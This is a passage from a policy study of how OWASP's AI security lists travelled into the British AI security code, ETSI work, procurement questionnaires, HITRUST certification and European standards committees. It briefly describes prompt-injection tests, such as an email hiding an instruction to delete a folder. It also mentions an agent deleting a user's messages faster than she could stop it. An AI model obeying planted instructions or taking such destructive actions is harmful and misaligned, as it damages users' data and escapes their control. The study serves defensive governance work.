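**End of life.** Principle 13 was new in the final code. It requires a company that retires an AI system to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely, and sets similar rules for transferring a model or its training data to someone else. DSIT says it added the principle because of the consultation, a Council of Europe declaration that uses the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle, and a wish to match other international work. The code lists no sources under Principle 13.

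OWASP's list for language models covers weaknesses in working software, and none of its ten entries deals with retiring a system. Careless disposal could lead to sensitive information disclosure, which is on the list, but a developer reading that entry would not learn how to retire a system safely. NetSPI found a similar gap when it compared OWASP's web list with the payment card rules.

Principle 10, on informing and supporting users, has no listed sources either, though the draft tied it to the NCSC's guidelines. It requires operators to explain how they use people's data and to tell users about the system's limitations and possible failures. OWASP's 2023 list included overreliance, and the draft code used that word when recommending that companies explain a system's limits. The final code omits the word, but DSIT strengthened the duty to explain limitations by changing "should" to "shall".

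### Officials leave bias out and the guide brings some of it back

DSIT limited the code to security from the start. The call for views explains that other parts of government were working on wider issues such as safety. Half of the 100 respondents who answered the question on further provisions wanted them, and DSIT reports that a significant amount of their feedback concerned ethics, bias, safety and similar subjects. Probably few respondents raised these subjects, since DSIT says that fewer than 15% mentioned any one theme, which is at most seven of the 48 who gave details.

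DSIT rejected these suggestions as out of scope. It replied that another unit was working on bias and that safety was partly the responsibility of the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. It also changed "safety" to "security" in a provision about protecting data, to make the scope clearer.

The consultation did lead to one broader requirement. At the suggestion of a few respondents, provision 2.2 now says that AI systems must withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Unexpected inputs and system failure can happen without an attacker, so the final code covers more than attacks, even though it dropped the draft's broader testing requirement.

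The guide goes further than the code by including some material on bias, copyright and unethical use. Sotiropoulos includes it because, he argues, poor security often causes these problems or makes them worse. That reason is unconvincing for bias, since a recruitment tool that learned from a company's past preference for men would be unfair even if nobody could hack it. His advice is still useful. For a chatbot used in hiring, he recommends regularly reviewing a sample of the candidates it flagged as unsuitable, and checking whether the human reviewers were right to agree or disagree with it. He rates bias as a high risk in recruitment and a low risk when the same software summarises internal documents.

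He also warns against designing oversight so that people learn "to simply click an approve button". With the email assistant, a confirmation step protects a mailbox only if the employee reads what they are confirming.

In this case, the OWASP leader wrote a broader document than the officials did. DSIT set the limits of the code by dividing the work among its own teams, so it would be hard to blame practitioners for those limits.

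### The plan for ETSI

DSIT chose ETSI because it gives industry a key role, usually works quickly and publishes its standards free of charge, whereas CEN and CENELEC sell theirs. The British government also knew ETSI well because it had led work there on the security of AI data supply chains.

Some respondents wanted DSIT to concentrate on other standards bodies or on American and European initiatives. DSIT answered that it was already taking part in those.

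DSIT had planned to submit the code in September 2024, but in a January 2025 press release it was still promising to send it to ETSI's Securing AI committee (DSIT, 2025). The code was to become the basis of a technical specification, TS 104 223, and Sotiropoulos's guide the basis of a companion document, TR 104 128. According to the NCSC slides, the guide went to ETSI, where AI and security experts were to review it before approval and publication.

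DSIT also promised to update its own code and guide to match whatever ETSI adopted. This reverses the usual order, in which a standards body follows the government's text. The promise spares companies from reconciling two slightly different versions, but it also lets members of a standards committee, many of them from industry, change British government guidance. OWASP's material may also reach an international document, because Sotiropoulos's guide went to ETSI with its OWASP references included. Comparing his guide with TR 104 128 would show how many of those references the committee kept.

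The code is voluntary, and DSIT decided against making it compulsory for the time being, though it said in 2024 that it would keep regulation of AI security under consideration. The government has based mandatory requirements on a voluntary code before, with its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected consumer products.

The code could also spread through contracts without any new law. Provision 2.7 requires companies to investigate any outside provider they use, and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the code. Under the guide, a company building a chatbot should ask its cloud and language model suppliers for evidence that they follow it. A supplier that never chose to adopt the code may therefore have to show that it complies in order to keep a customer.

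## Procurement checklists, certificates and insurance

Companies that buy an AI email assistant usually can't inspect how the seller built it, so they rely on questionnaires, certificates and test reports. Audit guidelines and a security certificate already draw on OWASP's list for language models. There is much less evidence that tenders and insurance policies do.

### OWASP's checklist for buyers

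OWASP's *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024) began as a draft by Sandy Dunn in November 2023. OWASP released version 1.0 the following February for executives, lawyers and privacy staff as well as security teams. It covers 13 areas, and most of its items concern the buyer's own organisation. For example, a company should list the AI tools its staff already use, decide who is responsible for AI risks and publish rules on acceptable use.

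A few checklist items concern the supplier. OWASP tells buyers to request outside audits, penetration tests and code reviews, both at the start and later on, and to ask how often the supplier tests its resilience. A company buying a recruitment tool should ask how the supplier trained and monitors the model, and keep track of any corrections the supplier made to avoid bias. Some of these items require a test report, but the supplier can satisfy others just by answering the question.

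OWASP's checklist covers safety, legal, financial and reputational risks as well as attacks. OWASP tells buyers to review their liability if an AI system injures someone or damages property, and warns that ordinary liability insurance probably won't fully cover the use of AI. It also recommends red teaming, but says it cannot validate every real-world harm and that companies also need other kinds of assessment.

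The checklist has no pass mark, and OWASP says it is not exhaustive. A company could tick "Review insurance coverage" after five minutes' work or after an afternoon's. Still, OWASP's John Sotiropoulos said the checklist would help the organisation "unify AI security advice", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*.

### Choosing someone to run the tests

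Buyers can find it hard to choose a competent red-team tester because the term "red teaming" covers such different services. In early 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help buyers spot superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings.

The fullest public account is Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. OWASP divides AI products into simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, which can use tools or work in groups. For simple systems, a tester should hold long conversations with the model, adopt different personas and attack its document retrieval. For advanced systems, the tester should also check what happens when the model calls tools or carries memories between sessions. One test is whether an ordinary user can manipulate an agent into using an administrator's tools.

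OWASP's warning signs include:

- a stock library of jailbreaks that the vendor presents as original work;
- claims of one-click testing or complete coverage;
- tests that look only at what the model writes and ignore the actions it takes;
- a severity score that the vendor can't explain.

Under the criteria, a good vendor can reproduce its findings, has people verify the serious ones and keeps logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. It can also say how long it keeps the customer's data and whether it will send that data to another company's model. Requiring this evidence about the vendor should make its report more useful.

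Some of the suggested measures would detect failures that no attacker caused. OWASP suggests measuring how often the model makes things up in simple systems, and how often tools misfire in agents, which could include an email assistant deleting the wrong folder.

In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), the German testing firm usd welcomed the guide but made three criticisms. It argued that the division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also argued that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and concentrates on the AI, when a real assessment should include the surrounding software. All three criticisms are reasonable, though usd sells the expert-led tests it recommends.

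### Which buying documents use the list?

California has one of the more demanding public forms. State bodies must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) whenever they buy or renew generative AI, or build their own system. The body's chief information officer fills it in, not the seller. A second part, for systems the officer rates as moderate or high risk, lists mandatory safeguards with boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A".

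The first mandatory safeguard is that people verify the accuracy of the system's output. Another is that the state can keep providing the same service if the system fails or gives inaccurate results. Both apply whether or not there is an attacker. The form also requires written answers on how the public can appeal against an error. One safeguard, that the system "will not have the potential to degrade public services", is hard to tick truthfully because any software that deals with the public has some potential to do that.

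Some of the form's optional sample safeguards closely follow OWASP's 2023 wording, although the form does not list OWASP among its references. It advises officials to "Treat the model as any other user" and to encode the model's output against unwanted JavaScript or Markdown. It also lists "crafty inputs" as a risk, an odd phrase that OWASP used in 2023 to explain prompt injection. Someone at the department probably copied from OWASP or from a document that had.

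The form loses some of the original meaning. It warns that crafty inputs "can train the back end LLM", but a prompt injection normally changes only how the model handles its current input. It also lists the advice to keep outside content separate from users' prompts, which is a defence against prompt injection, under a risk about manipulated training data. OWASP's apparent influence is limited to the optional samples, and the mandatory safeguards address other topics.

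American universities share a questionnaire called HECVAT, which the seller fills in. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, says on its official page, *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, that the questionnaire covers security, privacy, accessibility and compliance. In February 2025, version 4 added questions on AI that community volunteers had written, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). Most of the people named in EDUCAUSE's *Get to Know the HECVAT Volunteers* work for universities, and a few work for compliance firms.

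One HECVAT question resembles part of OWASP's entry on excessive agency. *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, a page on the unofficial site HECVAT Pro, paraphrases the question as asking whether the AI starts with minimal permissions and gains more only when it needs them. The site gives the question a weight of ten, the highest. The resemblance is weak evidence of OWASP's influence, as it is for the British code's provision on permissions. The preferred answer is yes, which a seller can give without supplying a test result.

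The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security controls for cloud services. Its *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tells companies to review their AI audit policies every year and to "Incorporate guidance from AI-specific frameworks like" NIST's and OWASP's. A company could satisfy this with a well-written paragraph in a policy document. The advice on testing is in a separate document, *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, which tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

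The Alliance doesn't specify an edition of the OWASP list, so companies that follow its advice will probably switch to each new one at their annual review. Readers of the British guide may do the same.

### How OWASP's advice became a certificate requirement

The AI security certification from HITRUST, an American certification body, is the clearest link between the list and a condition that someone checks. It has 44 requirements, which HITRUST labels as drafts in its specification. Beside each requirement, HITRUST cites where other organisations discuss the same subject, down to the individual bullet point.

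One HITRUST requirement covers output encoding, which means converting a model's text so that another program displays it instead of running it as code. HITRUST matches this requirement to one bullet in OWASP's 2023 list, five in the 2025 edition and one in the governance checklist. It also cites government guidelines on secure AI development. The heading over these references presents them as places where sources have "discussed" the subject, so they don't prove that HITRUST wrote the requirement from OWASP's text, but they show that it read the list closely and treated it as an authority alongside government guidance.

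Another requirement, which applies directly to the email assistant, is that people must be able to evaluate a model's output before relying on it and to "intervene in AI model-initiated actions (e.g., sending emails, modifying records)" if they think it necessary. HITRUST maps this requirement to the entry on excessive agency in both editions of OWASP's list. HITRUST records the edition beside each entry number, so the references remain correct despite OWASP's reordering of the list in 2026.

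An assessor looks for a policy, a procedure and evidence that the company has put the requirement into practice. They also check whether the company measures how well the requirement is working and deals with any problems. In HITRUST's example of a practical check, the assessor reviews the application and confirms that a person can intervene. An assessment like this is much stronger than a questionnaire, where the seller may be the only one who has checked the answers.

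HITRUST says its certificate covers security "but not every AI risk", and leaves safety, fairness and privacy to other assessments. The boundary is looser than this suggests, because HITRUST's *Appendix AI security threats* includes excessive agency and confabulation (a model confidently stating something false), both of which can do damage without an attacker.

The table shows what each document demands and how it relates to OWASP's list.

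| Document | Who completes or checks it | Link to OWASP's LLM list | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's risk assessment | The state body that is buying | Similar wording in optional samples | Ticks, written answers and signatures |
| HECVAT's question on permissions | The seller | Similar subject | A yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | The seller, then an auditor | Named as an example | A policy document, with test records under a separate heading |
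| HITRUST certificate | An assessor | Cited by entry and bullet | Policies, procedures and a check of the application |

### Have tenders and insurers adopted it?

Some vendors describe much wider use. Braidwood (2026), in *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026*, writes that OWASP's list for agents was already "in widespread vendor RFP cycles" in the first quarter of 2026. An RFP (request for proposals) is a document inviting sellers to bid. OWASP had published the list only in December 2025, so it would have had to spread within four months.

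That is possible, because a buyer can paste ten headings into a tender in a few minutes. But Braidwood runs GLACIS, a company that gains if sellers think buyers will ask about these lists. GLACIS also offers a questionnaire of more than 80 questions, mapped to OWASP's lists and several other frameworks. The questionnaire shows that buyers could use the lists, but not that many do.

A researcher could test the claim by sampling public tenders for AI software from before and after OWASP published each list. For each tender that names a list, the researcher would record whether bidders had to supply a test result, a document or just an assurance. The count would miss private companies, which rarely publish their tenders, so a shortage of public examples would be weak evidence against Braidwood's claim. There is currently little evidence for it either.

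The claims about insurance are even harder to check. HECVAT Pro tells sellers that restricting an AI's permissions "reduces your cyber insurance premiums", but names no insurer and gives no figure. Confirming this would require an insurer's pricing rules, or quotes for two companies that differ only in their AI permissions.

Insurers have a reason to look beyond attacks. If an email assistant deletes a customer's records, the customer's loss is the same whether a hacker or a software fault caused it. A letter from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind the AI standard AIUC-1, is consistent with this. AIUC was responding to a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The company agreed with a list of risks that included declining model performance and unauthorised actions as well as cyberattacks,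 and found no major category missing. The letter shows how AIUC thinks about risk in finance, but it is not evidence that any insurance policy depends on OWASP's list.

The vendors are partly right, because at least one certification body and one set of audit guidelines use the list by name. Both matter to companies that sell software. Widespread use in tenders and insurance remains unconfirmed.

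### Two truthful answers about an email assistant

Suppose a buyer turns OWASP's definition of excessive agency into a question for companies that sell email assistants:

*Do you limit the assistant's functions, permissions and autonomy to what its task requires?*

Seller A's assistant can read a mailbox and draft replies, but it cannot send or delete anything because the seller never gave it those tools. Seller A answers yes.

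Seller B describes its assistant's task as managing the mailbox. The assistant can send messages to anyone and delete whole folders, since managing a mailbox involves both. An administrator can turn on a confirmation step, but it is off by default. Seller B also truthfully answers yes.

The two products get the same mark, though a malicious email or a misunderstanding could do far more damage through B's. The answer leaves out what the assistant can do, whom it can write to, which actions need approval and whether anyone has tested the limits. The word "task" weakens the question because the seller decides how broad the task is.

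A yes also does little to separate careful sellers from careless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sellers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 85% of the rest can truthfully answer yes. After a yes, the probability that the seller is careful is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

Before the buyer asked, the probability that the seller was careful was 50%. A no is much more informative than a yes. Only 5% of careful sellers would answer no, against 15% of the others, so a no lowers the probability to 25%. The question is reasonably good at picking out sellers to worry about but poor at identifying the safe ones.

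An assessor checking HITRUST's requirement would get more information, because they examine the application. But the requirement is only that people be able to intervene, and Seller B's product might meet it with a stop button. Summer Yue was also able to stop her agent, but only after running to her computer. If an assistant deletes two messages a second and the employee takes three minutes to reach the button, the assistant will have deleted 360 messages. HITRUST separately requires limits on a generative model's privileges, which might catch the problem earlier, depending again on what the assessor thinks the assistant needs.

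Better questions would make the sellers describe their products:

| Question | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions can the assistant take by default? | Read and draft | Read, draft, send and delete |
| Which of these need a person's approval? | None, since it only drafts | None, unless an administrator changes the setting |
| Does software outside the model enforce the limits? | Yes, the tools to send and delete do not exist | Only if the confirmation step is on |
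| How much could it delete before someone stopped it? | Nothing | Possibly the whole mailbox |

The buyer could then ask for two test logs. One would show the assistant reading an email with a hidden instruction to delete a folder. The other would show it working through a large, ordinary mailbox with no attacker. The second test is closer to what went wrong for Yue.

These questions take longer to answer and to read, and the answers are harder to score. Reviewers can also recover the missing detail by talking to developers. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* takes its structure from OWASP's list, but the university's security team uses it to start a discussion with the developers. Many of the questions are open, so developers have to explain how the system works. This suits a university reviewing code it can see, but a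 small customer of a large software company will seldom get the same access.

### What happens to "excessive agency" in a crosswalk

Crosswalks let a company reuse its existing controls. If a control already covers one of OWASP's risks, the company doesn't have to create a new one or audit it separately. The consultancy dig8ital calls this "vocabulary translation" and tells security teams to read "excessive agency" as a violation of least privilege, the old rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

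Much of this translation is sound, but OWASP's definition has three parts: functions, permissions and autonomy. Least privilege deals well with permissions but less well with autonomy, which is whether the assistant may use a permission without asking anyone. An employee may have good reason to let an assistant delete messages and still want to approve each deletion.

Other organisations have translated the term in their own ways:

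| Organisation | What it matches to excessive agency | What the match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| dig8ital | A violation of least privilege | Acting without approval |
| RAND | Letting only authorised users reach the model | What the model does for an authorised user |
| Fluid Attacks | A threat from an attacker who has logged in | Failures without an attacker |
| TrustAtlas | Number of integrations, documentation and legal jurisdiction | Whether the limits work |

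RAND, an American research organisation, makes the match in one row of a long table of security controls, and may well deal with the model's own powers elsewhere in the table. But a company that relied on this row alone would have done nothing about Yue's case, because she was an authorised user of her own mailbox.

The security company Fluid Attacks keeps OWASP's full definition in its catalogue entry *Excessive LLM agency*, and sensibly recommends that a person approve sensitive actions. But the catalogue's format narrows the definition. Each entry has a field for the threat, which the company filled here with "Authenticated attacker from the Internet". The entry also gives an expected repair time of 60 minutes, which might be enough to remove one permission but is hardly enough to redesign how an assistant asks for approval.

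TrustAtlas, which scores software vendors, departs furthest from the original. TrustAtlas' *LLM06* reasonably treats the number of connected tools as a sign of how much damage an agent could do. It also counts how clearly a vendor documents the agent's limits, and which countries' laws apply. A vendor could clearly document excessive permissions and still score well on documentation. In its overview of the whole list, TrustAtlas acknowledges that OWASP has not formally adopted the mapping, and offers it as a way to use the language that a customer's auditors "already speak".

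### Why sellers, buyers and security firms like a shared list

Shared questions save work. If 50 software companies each sell to 200 universities, they must complete 10,000 questionnaires when every university has its own form, but only 50 when all the universities use a common one. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* lists faster purchasing for both sides as a reason to use HECVAT. According to Wolfia, which helps sellers with security questionnaires, EDUCAUSE lets a seller send the same completed file to any number of customers.

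This works because the file describes the product and not any particular campus. That is a drawback when assessing excessive agency, because an assistant's actual permissions depend on which mailboxes a university connects and which settings its administrators change. A seller's answer about the default settings may be accurate at the time of sale but no longer apply a month later.

Sellers also have an incentive to find an answer that always passes. Wolfia's *How do you prevent prompt injection attacks in your AI features?* (2026) offers them an expert response to adapt. Its advice to use layered defences, limited permissions and adversarial tests is good, but a seller with weak defences can adapt the same text, so a buyer learns little about the product from a fluent answer. Some buyers are learning to use AI to read the answers. EDUCAUSE (2026) ran an online session in August on using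 generative AI to analyse HECVAT responses and write follow-up questions, which also covered the risks and the role of human experts. Writing follow-up questions is a good use of AI because they are what a yes-or-no form most lacks.

Security firms benefit from the OWASP list because it gives their products a recognisable set of problems to solve. They can easily reuse the 2025 edition, since its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they give credit (OWASP, 2024). Compliance also helps sell tests. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* recommends the company's test to customers who need to meet requirements such as the EU AI Act, and to those who want to check a product before launch.

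Independent testing of the security products themselves is more useful to buyers. SecureIQLab (2026) organised a test plan for such products around OWASP's list. The plan covers both attacks and false positives, in which a product blocks harmless text. A filter that blocked every email would stop all prompt injections, so a test that didn't count false positives would rate it highly. A good score applies only to the filter, so a customer who buys an email assistant with a highly rated filter still doesn't know whether the assistant can delete a mailbox.

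Companies that certify and score security have a commercial interest in promoting these checks. HITRUST praises the guidance from OWASP, NIST and others, but argues that the industry lacks a robust way to check that companies follow it, a service HITRUST sells. Its argument has merit, as the two email assistants show.

Small buyers probably gain the most from shared lists. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2026) reports that 63% of higher education institutions have no formal process for managing risks from suppliers. SaltyCloud sells software for managing these risks, but the figure is plausible, since few small colleges can afford a specialist in AI security. Small colleges also have little bargaining power. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education* gives the example of Lila, who could easily negotiate special deals when she worked at a prestigious research university, because vendors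 liked to advertise the connection. Vendors have no such reason to offer deals to her new employer, Middlevale.

A college like Middlevale is unlikely to persuade a large software company to answer a questionnaire written by the college. It can instead ask for a HECVAT file that the company has already completed for richer customers, and check whether the company claims to limit its AI's permissions by default. If it doesn't, the college has found a problem it might otherwise have missed, but even if it does, someone still needs to ask what the assistant can delete.

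## What carries a practice from practitioners to officials

The table compares the seven cases. The evidence column gives the strongest grade of evidence that officials borrowed the practice.

| Origin | Carrier | Destination | Time taken | Evidence | What changed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's web list, 2003 | The published list, helped by contact with Visa | Payment card rules | Under two years | Copied text | Headings for raising awareness became items to audit |
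| OWASP's list for language models, May 2023 | An unfinished public draft | US health department advisory | Two months | Citation | Nothing known |
| The term "prompt injection", September 2022 | Blogs, press and research papers | NIST's glossary | 16 months | Copied text | The meaning drifted towards jailbreaks, then partly back |
| DEF CON exercise, August 2023 | Organisers working with the White House | US executive order | 11 weeks | Contact between the two, influence doubtful | A public contest became tests by companies |
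| OWASP AI Exchange, 2022 | Rob van der Veer | ISO/IEC 27090 and a draft European standard | About four years, with the European text unfinished | Same person in both places | The European draft took its categories from the AI Act |
| OWASP's list for language models, May 2023 | John Sotiropoulos | Guide to the British code | 20 months | Citation, by an OWASP leader | General advice became examples for meeting a government code |
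| OWASP's list for language models, May 2023 | A certification body's crosswalk | HITRUST certificate | Unclear | Citation | Advice became requirements that an assessor checks |

The speed of adoption seems to depend on how many people have to agree. Visa could put OWASP's headings into its own rules, while a European standard needs consensus in a working group and then a vote by countries. Legal or contractual force doesn't explain the delay, since Visa could enforce its rules and still adopted the list within two years.

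All seven practices travelled at least part of the way, so the table can't show what makes a practice succeed. Showing that would require comparing them with practices that officials ignored. The cases include a few partial failures, such as when the British officials removed red teaming from their code.

### How practitioners' text gets in

Two people connect OWASP's AI projects with much of the official work. A conference biography published by OWASP describes van der Veer as its official liaison with CEN and CENELEC and a co-editor in the European working group on AI security. He could therefore propose text as OWASP's liaison and help edit it as a co-editor. Sotiropoulos co-led the list for language models and wrote the British guide. According to the AI Exchange's list of contributors, he was also the Exchange's liaison to several institutes.

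A practice can reach officials without someone who works with both them and practitioners. NIST, for example, copied part of a definition from a public blog post, directly or through another source. Having such a person matters more when a committee keeps its drafts confidential and outsiders can't tell what it needs.

Text free of copyright also helps. Experts who contribute to a CEN or CENELEC standard assign those bodies the right to exploit their contribution, according to the European Commission. Had the AI Exchange's text been under copyright, getting permission from all 83 contributors could have been tedious. Freedom from copyright isn't essential, though, since OWASP's list for language models has spread under a licence that requires credit.

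Official deadlines gave practitioners a better opening. In late 2025, according to ETUC, Commission officials blamed the delays in the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport writes that the working group he convenes had not standardised a provision on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, partly because the committee lacked specific knowledge, and that "help would be welcomed". The provision was also less urgent because it was a permission rather than a requirement, but nobody seems to have brought a usable draft, as van der Veer did for security.

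*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on how standards are drafted. Shrishak says drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame." An officer on a national AI committee told the group that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

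Officials may reject a practice even if a written standard for it already exists. American technology companies pushed for the committee to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on managing AI, for the AI Act's quality management duty. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because the standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

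The European security draft also changed after van der Veer reported its approval in February 2025. The Commission reviewed all the committee's drafts that month and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. ETUC reports that by December another Commission review had led the drafting team to begin "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". That rewrite could remove any OWASP wording in the early version, so practitioners had much less control over the final text than over the first draft they supplied.

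Officials and certifiers cited the short numbered lists or copied their headings, which takes little effort. The long AI Exchange spread differently, because a committee writing twelve pages of detailed measures needs more than ten headings. Crosswalks help the lists spread further, but they can spread a list's name without its content, as the British code's lists of sources did.

Practitioners now build such links deliberately. Van der Veer co-founded OpenCRE, which connects security standards to one another. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists NIST, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance among the founders of MOSAIC, a forum for coordinating AI security standards. If MOSAIC works, companies won't have to reconcile as many conflicting documents, but officials will have fewer independent opinions to compare.

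Vendors and the people who work with them have a commercial reason to promote frameworks. Van der Veer's employer, Software Improvement Group, advises companies on AI and security, and EXIN's *Bio* (2026) says he helped develop the course and exam for its AI Security Professional certificate. Such ties don't show that anyone adopted a framework, as the vendors' claims about tenders and insurance illustrate.

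### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

Officials may adopt a practice for reasons other than its merits. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 article by two American sociologists, asks why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as they try to change. DiMaggio and Powell give three reasons:

- pressure from governments or others on whom an organisation depends;
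- imitation of other organisations when nobody is sure what works;
- professional norms, which people learn through training and take with them from job to job.

*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts the example of WNET, a public television station in New York. Government cuts put the station under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

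Pressure explains why companies followed a practice after officials adopted it better than it explains why officials adopted it. Merchants followed the card rules because the card networks could enforce them, and software companies answer questionnaires because they want the sale. A European harmonised standard is voluntary, but the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* points out that most firms can't practically ignore the legal presumption it offers. But nobody forced Visa to copy OWASP. The European draft is the main exception, because the AI Act and the Commission's reviews constrained the people writing it.

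Imitation fits Visa's copying and the American health department's citation of an unfinished list. It fits California's purchasing form best, because a specialist would probably have caught the form's mistake about "crafty inputs". The mistake suggests that someone copied advice they didn't fully understand.

Professional norms fit the AI Exchange and the British guide, where security specialists wrote the official text. They also explain much of the spread of "prompt injection", since people who read the same papers and blogs tend to use the same words. The DEF CON exercise doesn't fit any of the three well, because the White House helped design it. Singapore's later exercise looks more like imitation, helped by hiring one of the same organisers.

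Imitation and professional norms are hard to separate in a single document, but they should develop differently over time. Imitation should decline as officials become surer of what works, while professional norms should grow stronger as governments hire more security specialists. A researcher could check whether copied mistakes become rarer in official guidance while citations of OWASP remain common.

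Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that this line of research concentrates on convergence and neglects how institutions diverge. The case of red teaming supports his objection, since American, British and Singaporean officials came to treat it quite differently. DiMaggio and Powell's theory explains why officials share a vocabulary better than it explains how they use it.

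### What happens when the outside text changes

A law or contract can make an outside document part of its own terms by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If a company's contract for its email assistant requires the supplier to address every risk in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, the supplier has duties whose details neither party wrote.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation of a publication into an American federal rule is "limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", and later revisions are not included. This stops a private organisation from changing federal rules by updating its website, but a rule can go on requiring outdated practice until an agency approves the new edition.

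In the EU, a revised harmonised standard should likewise need a new citation in the Official Journal before companies can rely on it.

The parties to a contract can choose their own arrangement. If the email assistant's contract names the 2025 edition, OWASP's August 2026 update changes nothing. If it requires the current edition, the supplier's duties change without either side signing anything. If it names no edition, the two sides may disagree about which one they meant. The earlier cases show several ways of using an outside text:

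| Use of the outside text | Example | Effect of a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the wording | Visa's first card rules | None until someone edits the copy |
| Citing a named edition | HITRUST's certificate | None until HITRUST updates the reference |
| Requiring the current version | The 2009 card rules, on one reading | The duty changes automatically |
| Citing an entry's number | "LLM03" in the British guide | The number may point to a different risk |

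A buyer who wants updates without surprises could specify an edition in the contract and give the supplier, say, six months to assess each new one. The contract should also identify the risks by name, since OWASP reuses its numbers for different risks.

Incorporation can also make public duties hard to access, because standards bodies often sell their documents. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by reference* (2014) records that American campaigners petitioned for a definition of "reasonably available", which incorporated texts are required to be. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. OWASP's free guides avoid this problem, but no legislature in the seven cases has incorporated one into law.

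### How far was this bottom-up?

"Bottom-up" describes the naming of prompt injection fairly well, since practitioners' posts came before the official definitions, but it is less accurate for most of the other cases. Academics supplied much of the explanation of jailbreaks and indirect injection, and the DEF CON tasks followed a White House document. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act also came before the AI Exchange.

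The Exchange began with more than volunteer work. It benefited from Software Improvement Group's own threat model, according to the company's press release *Advancing AI Security Together*. OWASP's conference biography of van der Veer describes the project as a way to "feed into ISO/IEC and AI Act standards", so he was partly writing for officials. The contributors' employers include Accenture, IBM and Capital One.

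Much of the movement was therefore between specialists who divide their time among companies, volunteer projects and committees. They may still know the subject better than anyone else available, but a minister who hears that a practice came from "the community" should ask who paid for the first draft.

### Who is missing?

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for members of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also describes most members as coming from industry, and says a lack of resources and awareness keeps others away.

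In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Consultants may explain much of the difference. If the survey let them call themselves independent, both results could be roughly right, because people employed directly by companies made up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. That sample also missed members who don't advertise their role, and the Commission put the total membership at more than 200. Publishing the survey's categories and response rate would help settle the matter.

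Head counts also don't show differences in power. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations, which have votes, while the bodies that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have none. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch AI committee and that civil society held two of the 89 on the British one.

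These groups do take part, and some have real influence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that handles risk and quality management. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI. But most experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described the barriers to meaningful civil society participation as prohibitive. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the committee's documents took nine months.

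Joining the AI Exchange is much easier. Anyone can propose an edit on GitHub or ask a question on Slack without paying a fee or joining a national delegation. The project bans advertising and asks contributors to disclose any connection to tools or articles they cite. Its contributors come from 25 countries, although 27 contributors list the United States. No contributor names a trade union or consumer organisation as an employer, so removing the formal barriers has not brought those groups in. People still need spare time, technical knowledge and a reason to work on a security guide.

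The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted more than 3,500 organisations in the consortium's temporary discussion groups in July 2024, but half of the representatives in its chartered groups came from 20 organisations.

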